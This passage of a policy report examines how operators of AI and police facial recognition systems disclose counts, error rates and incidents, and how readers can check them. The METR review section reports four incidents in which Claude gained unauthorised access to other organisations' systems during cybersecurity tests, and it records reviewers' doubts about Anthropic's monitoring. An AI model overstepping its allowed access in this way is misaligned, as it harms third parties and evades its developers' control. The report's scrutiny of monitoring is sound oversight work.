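Companies have only partly adopted this kind of reporting. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) described the company disclosures it had collected as "rudimentary forms" of such reports. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop is hard to interpret because they had changed many of the items and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. The low average is clearer evidence of limited disclosure than the drop is. The areas where companies disclosed least included how people use the models and with what effect.

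Anthropic's hub is fairly close to the proposal in some ways. Anthropic introduced it as a "periodic report" and has kept the same three counts for bans and appeals through four half-years. But Anthropic chose the counts itself, and the hub has no estimate of undetected violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) uses the official EU templates but covers only certain features of Claude.ai. OpenAI's post estimates how common a problem is, which is the harder part, but it doesn't give the method or cover the later stages.

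### What METR could see

Some evidence will stay private, but a developer can show it to an outsider who can publish a conclusion. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated as low the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It left some examples out of the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

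They thought the rating was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had much less confidence in the safeguards, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could not have learned this from the redacted report.

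METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so METR saw the evidence the company selected and not the underlying logs. Examples can also show that monitoring sometimes fails, but not how often. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, though it made no redactions.

Letting outsiders see the records can also expose mistakes before they have read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then gives an unusually full funnel for a much wider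 search:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Transcripts scanned for signs of internet access | about 481 million |
| Flagged, then reviewed by Claude | 9.2 million (1.9%) |
| Incidents of similar or worse severity | 4, all already known |

Finding all four incidents again is reassuring but a weak test of recall. A search that caught only half of incidents like these would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic could test the search better by planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts. The transcripts came from sources such as tests and training, so the company could search them without reading customers' conversations.

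METR's access has since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". But this doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

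Anthropic withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Neither reason applies very well to most of the empty rows in its stage table. As with DWP's fraud model, totals of conversations scored, flagged and read by a person would reveal little, and exact recall figures could be shared only with outside evaluators.

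## Checking a disclosure, and what happens after publication

Very few people will ever see inside an AI company as METR's evaluators did. Everyone else has to judge a system by the figures its operator publishes. A useful first step is to write the operator's claim as a fraction, with the top and bottom in words. For the Met's false alert rate of 0.0003%, the fraction is false alerts over faces scanned, so it can't answer a question about how often alerts are wrong. Seven questions then catch most problems:

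| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Do the stages add up? | Subtract each row from the one before and look for an explanation of the difference. Check subtotals against totals. |
| Does the unit stay the same? | Write the unit beside every count, and don't divide one count by another if the units differ. |
| Is the denominator the one the claim needs? | To find how often flags are wrong, divide by flags. To find how often the system flags innocent people, divide by innocent people. |
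| Who confirmed the outcomes? | Find out what evidence they used, and whether they knew about the flag. |
| Where are the unresolved and missed cases? | Calculate precision twice, treating every unresolved flag as right and then as wrong. Look for an estimate of misses. |
| Did the threshold or a definition change? | Look for dates and version numbers, and compare only periods with the same settings and rules. |
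| Do independent records agree? | Look for court, hospital, audit or complaint records covering the same place and period. |

A reader can answer the first three questions with little more than the disclosure and a calculator. The others usually require a second document. A bad answer limits which claims the figures can support, but it doesn't mean the operator is lying.

Secondary reports often get the denominator wrong. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's facial recognition software, a threshold of 55 produced about one false alert for every 5,700 people walking past. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports this as "1 in 5,700 matches", which would mean only 0.02% of alerts were wrong. In the hypothetical London crowd used earlier, 22% of alerts at that threshold were wrong.

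Sometimes a rate has two reasonable denominators. Officers in South Wales can scan the face of someone in front of them to check who it is. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), ethnic minority people made up 24% of those selected for these scans in 2025 but about 7% of the population, so they were about four times as likely per head to be scanned as other people. Population is the right denominator for measuring how the burden falls on residents. Judging whether officers single people out would require the number of people from each group that officers met.

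### Trying the questions on 291,341 searches

In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on *retrospective* facial recognition, in which police search for a face from an existing photo or video. POST explains that the software compares the image with a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records and lists the most similar ones. An operator verifies any match before passing it to investigators.

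CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article about the inspection, says that UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 216,000 searches. Some readers will take 74% for a success rate, but a search can return a possible match even if the person has never been in the database. If each comparison with a stranger has a small chance $\varphi$ of passing the threshold, the share of such searches that return somebody is:

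$$1-(1-\varphi)^{16{,}500{,}000}$$

Even at a $\varphi$ of one in 12 million, this comes to 75%. At one in 100 million it is 15%. The calculation is rough because it treats the comparisons as independent, and operators may have removed some bad matches before anyone counted the 74%. But it shows that the published figure is consistent with either a system that mostly finds the right person or one that mostly finds lookalikes.

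The remaining searches are just as hard to interpret. In about 76,000 of them, either the person wasn't in the database or the software failed to find them, and these explanations have very different implications.

A disclosure should also state the threshold whenever it gives the share of these searches that return a potential match, because changing the threshold can change that share substantially. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce bias, which cut the share from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision after forces complained of fewer leads.

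Bot Mutiny, citing a Guardian article, reports that the inspectors found some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In "a small number of cases", officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

How worrying that is depends on how many cases the inspectors examined, which Bot Mutiny doesn't give. If they found three such cases in a random sample of 60 searches with a possible match, for example, the national total would be about 10,800 a year, but if the sample was 3,000, it would be about 200. The questions apply to a watchdog's findings as much as to an operator's.

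The same checks apply to news reports. CaraComp says the inspectors found that police don't always log their use of the technology. Bot Mutiny attributes that claim to Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The inspectors may have found the same thing, but anyone quoting it as an official finding should first check that it appears in their report.

Government announcements tend to omit the figures for some stages. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the Croydon cameras with 173 arrests but doesn't give the number of faces scanned or alerts raised. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the year before, without giving the change in similar areas that had no cameras. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their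 conditions. The year before, they stopped 30 and found three in breach. In both years, at least nine in ten of these stops found no breach.

### Who can insist on an answer

Only some bodies can demand answers to these questions. In the UK, the ICO can require organisations to hand over information about their use of personal data. The police inspectorate examines forces' files and interviews their staff. Committees of MPs can call officials to give evidence, as the Public Accounts Committee did with DWP. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, will look at whether police technology is "delivering the intended benefits", so the committee is well placed to ask what happened after those 216,000 possible matches.

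These powers are of little use to a regulator that doesn't know there is a problem. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it had learned only the week before about bias in the algorithm used for the national database searches, even though it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Routine publication of results by ethnic group might have revealed the bias much sooner.

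The episode also shows what an independent check can add. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* said the police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias, but also that the Home Office had asked the inspectorate to investigate. The inspectors then found that some investigators didn't understand what a match was, which makes the police's earlier confidence hard to justify.

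The ICO has also audited the police. Its recommendations cover matters such as checking accuracy and reducing the risk of bias. It made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Acceptance is an early stage, and the public would also need to know how many of the 107 the forces carried out and whether anyone checked. Published audits can also lack detail. Computer Weekly found that the summary of an earlier ICO audit, of South Wales and Gwent police, gave little information about each recommendation beyond its priority and the type of facial recognition it covered.

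The government now plans clearer legal rules for police use of facial recognition. In its response to a public consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Forces would have to use systems that had passed independent tests for bias. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the response also calls for proper evaluation and continuing review.

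The Home Office's announcement includes no duty to publish alerts, actions or confirmed outcomes. Such a duty could still appear in the planned Police Reform Bill or in the code of practice that will accompany it. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster asks which oversight arrangements will go into the law itself and which into the code. A duty to publish would be safer in the law, because ministers can usually change a code more easily. Webster also asks whether the new body will have enough resources, which it will need to check the counts that forces send it.

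### Legal duties elsewhere

Other laws on AI require more recording than publishing:

| Rule | What the organisation must do | Who receives it | Does the public get a usage total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life | Mainly the provider itself | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases | National authority | No |
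| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Describe the tool, including how much the organisation uses it | The public | Only if the organisation doesn't withhold it |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | State emergency office | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | The state | No |

The EU's monitoring duty comes closest to requiring a stage table, since a provider can hardly analyse performance without counting flags and outcomes. But the duty falls on the company that supplies the system, while the police force or benefits agency that uses it holds most of the outcome data. The Act also exempts sensitive operational data held by law enforcement. A separate provision requires those who search recorded images for faces to send the authorities annual reports, which also exclude sensitive operational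 data.

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The dates may have changed, so anyone relying on these duties would need to check the current text of the Act.

The UK standard is government policy, not law. Central government departments must follow it, but police forces don't have to. Under the standard, departments publish a description of each tool rather than yearly counts, and DWP's record for its advances model shows how much a department can leave out.

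### Why an incident count is not a rate

The American laws apply to the developers of the most advanced AI models and cover only severe incidents, so many companies will probably report none in a typical year. Even when there are reports, their number depends on how much people use the system ($U$), how often that use causes an incident ($h$), and what share of incidents somebody notices and reports ($d$).

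$$\text{reported incidents} = U \times h \times d$$

Suppose a company reports 10 incidents in one year and 30 in the next. The table shows three explanations for the second year:

| | Conversations | Share of incidents reported | Actual incidents | Incidents per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 billion | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 2 billion | 20% | 150 | 75 |
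| Second year, if use grew fivefold | 5 billion | 20% | 150 | 30 |
| Second year, if use doubled and reporting improved | 2 billion | 60% | 50 | 25 |

The same 30 reports could mean that the system became 50% more dangerous per conversation or half as dangerous, and a newspaper would probably run the same headline whichever was true.

Adding a usage total would let readers calculate a minimum incident rate. With two billion conversations, 30 reports mean at least 15 incidents per billion. The share that goes unreported would still be unknown, but a company could estimate it by searching a random sample of its logs, at least for incidents common enough to appear in the sample. A usage total also helps readers interpret a count of zero, which is mildly reassuring over a billion conversations but means almost nothing over ten thousand.

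An incident report, unlike a rate, can still let a regulator find out what went wrong in time to stop it from happening again, which is the main purpose of these laws.

### What operators did next

Campaigners often assume that an operator will have to change its behaviour once the figures are public. The record is mixed:

| Disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|
| Chicago's gunshot alerts, 2021 | The city switched the system off in September 2024 |
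| New York's gunshot alerts, 2024 | Police rejected advice not to renew without a fuller evaluation, but the Comptroller later declined to register a renewal |
| DWP's fairness figures for its advances model, 2025 | DWP promised to retrain the model |
| Bias in the UK's national face database searches, 2025 | An inspection, and a new algorithm due in 2027, while searches continued |
| London's railway facial recognition trial, 2026 | British Transport Police extended and widened it, despite no arrests from matches |

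The auditors' figures were about equally unflattering in Chicago and New York, but what happened to the systems depended on who had the power to act on the figures. Chicago kept ShotSpotter for three years after its inspector general's report. It ended the contract only after Brandon Johnson, who had promised to do so, became mayor, and even then most of the City Council wanted to keep the system. The figures gave opponents a strong argument, but ending the contract took an election. In New York, the police could reject the auditors' advice, but the Comptroller's office also registers city contracts, a power few auditors have.

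DWP's promise is weaker evidence than it looks. It appeared in the same document as the figures, so public reaction to them can't have caused it. DWP may have made the promise because it knew it would have to publish, or it may have planned to retrain the model anyway. Readers can test the promise by checking whether the next set of ratios improves.

The national database is probably the best example of publication leading to action. The bias became public in December 2025, the inspectorate reported within a year, and the Home Office says it has tested a replacement that is "highly accurate and without bias". But police kept using the old algorithm in the meantime. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported more than 250,000 searches in 2024, so the total appears to have grown. Checking the claim that the new algorithm has no bias requires knowing, above all, which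 threshold the testers used and whether police will use the same one.

ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live deployments before the regulator's audit, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. Biometric Update notes that the force's public list of deployments ends with the 77th, on 26 August. The figures seem to have mattered here because the force looked at them itself. An operator that has to compile a stage table may learn from it even if nobody else reads it.

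A handful of well-known cases can't show how often disclosure works. They are a selected sample, much like appeals, because people rarely write about reports that were ignored. Comparing similar systems with and without disclosure would help, but there is little research of that kind.

The closest well-known study concerns benchmark results. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* audit named three companies whose software often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women from photos. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini followed up in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), testing those three again along with two companies that the first audit had left out:

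| | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies improved a lot, and all of them did better than the two that had not been named. This is good evidence that naming companies can work, but it has limits. Nobody knows how the other two had performed earlier, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect. And fixing software is much easier than giving up a programme that a police force or a minister has publicly defended.

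Britain could run a better test. According to POST, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition in March 2026, and the government is paying for more vans. The new oversight body could collect full stage tables from every force but choose at random which of them publish in the first year. Comparing false alerts, stops and complaints in the two groups would show whether publication itself changed anything, although with so few forces only a large effect would be detectable.

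### The case against relying on the figures

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. New York's gunshot contract, under which extra false alerts raised the vendor's score, is one example. A sensible-looking target for facial recognition could go wrong too. Suppose a police deployment produces 20 correct alerts for wanted people and five false ones, so 20% of alerts are false, and the force must get this below 10%. It adds local people with court conditions to the watchlist because they walk past every day, and they trigger 30 more correct alerts. Now five of the 55 alerts, or 9%, are false (ignoring any extra mistakes from the longer list). The force has met its target by stopping more people, most of whom did nothing wrong, and has caught no more wanted people.

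Activity targets have a similar problem. According to Biometric Update, in 2025 the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to check images against the databases before closing any investigation. An officer can satisfy that rule by searching with a photo that has no real chance of matching. The 2026 inspection found people uploading blurred images and images with several faces. There is no evidence that the rule caused this, but these uploads would look like progress in a count of searches.

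The best defence is to publish counts that move in opposite directions when someone games one of them. In the watchlist example, a breakdown of alerts by category would expose the trick. It also helps not to tie payments or promotions to any single rate, though a force that wants good publicity could still choose a flattering definition.

Publishing the counts behind every rate would answer the objection that operators will always quote the rate that suits them, and that more numbers give them more to choose from. Critics choose their figures too. CaraComp cites a finding that one of the best facial recognition systems wrongly matched West African women older than 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This compares two very different groups and, without the underlying rates, doesn't show how often either would face a false match. With the counts, each side could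 recalculate the other's rates, but this works only if somebody does it. Most people will see the announcement and not the spreadsheet, which is a good reason to require the basic counts in the announcement itself.

Small numbers are a harder problem. A police officer quoted by Computer Weekly said there had been "no false alerts for several years" in South Wales. If there were 1,000 alerts in that time, the true share of alerts that are false is probably below 0.3%, but if there were only 50, it could be as high as 6%. Publishing the number of alerts and a margin of error would keep readers from overinterpreting the result, but wouldn't make the estimate more precise. Combining data from several forces would, but it could also hide a force that performs badly, since the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has seen differences in practice between forces. Forces should publish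 their own counts even when these are too small to interpret alone, because others can then add them up.

The deepest objection is that error rates may be irrelevant. A camera that never made a mistake would still scan everyone who walked past, and some people object to that. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) criticised police trials for unclear remedies for people harmed, a lack of public consultation, and an ethics body without independent experts in human rights or data protection. A perfect precision score would not address any of those criticisms. According to the Metropolitan Police, the judges who ruled in its favour found its policy lawful because it contained clear safeguards.

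Stage counts are relevant to the law, although they can't settle whether people should accept being scanned. Judges and regulators have to weigh an intrusion against its benefits, so they need to know how many people the police scanned, how many they stopped and what they found. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Without requiring proof that the software was biased by race or sex, the court ruled against the force partly because it had never taken reasonable steps to check.
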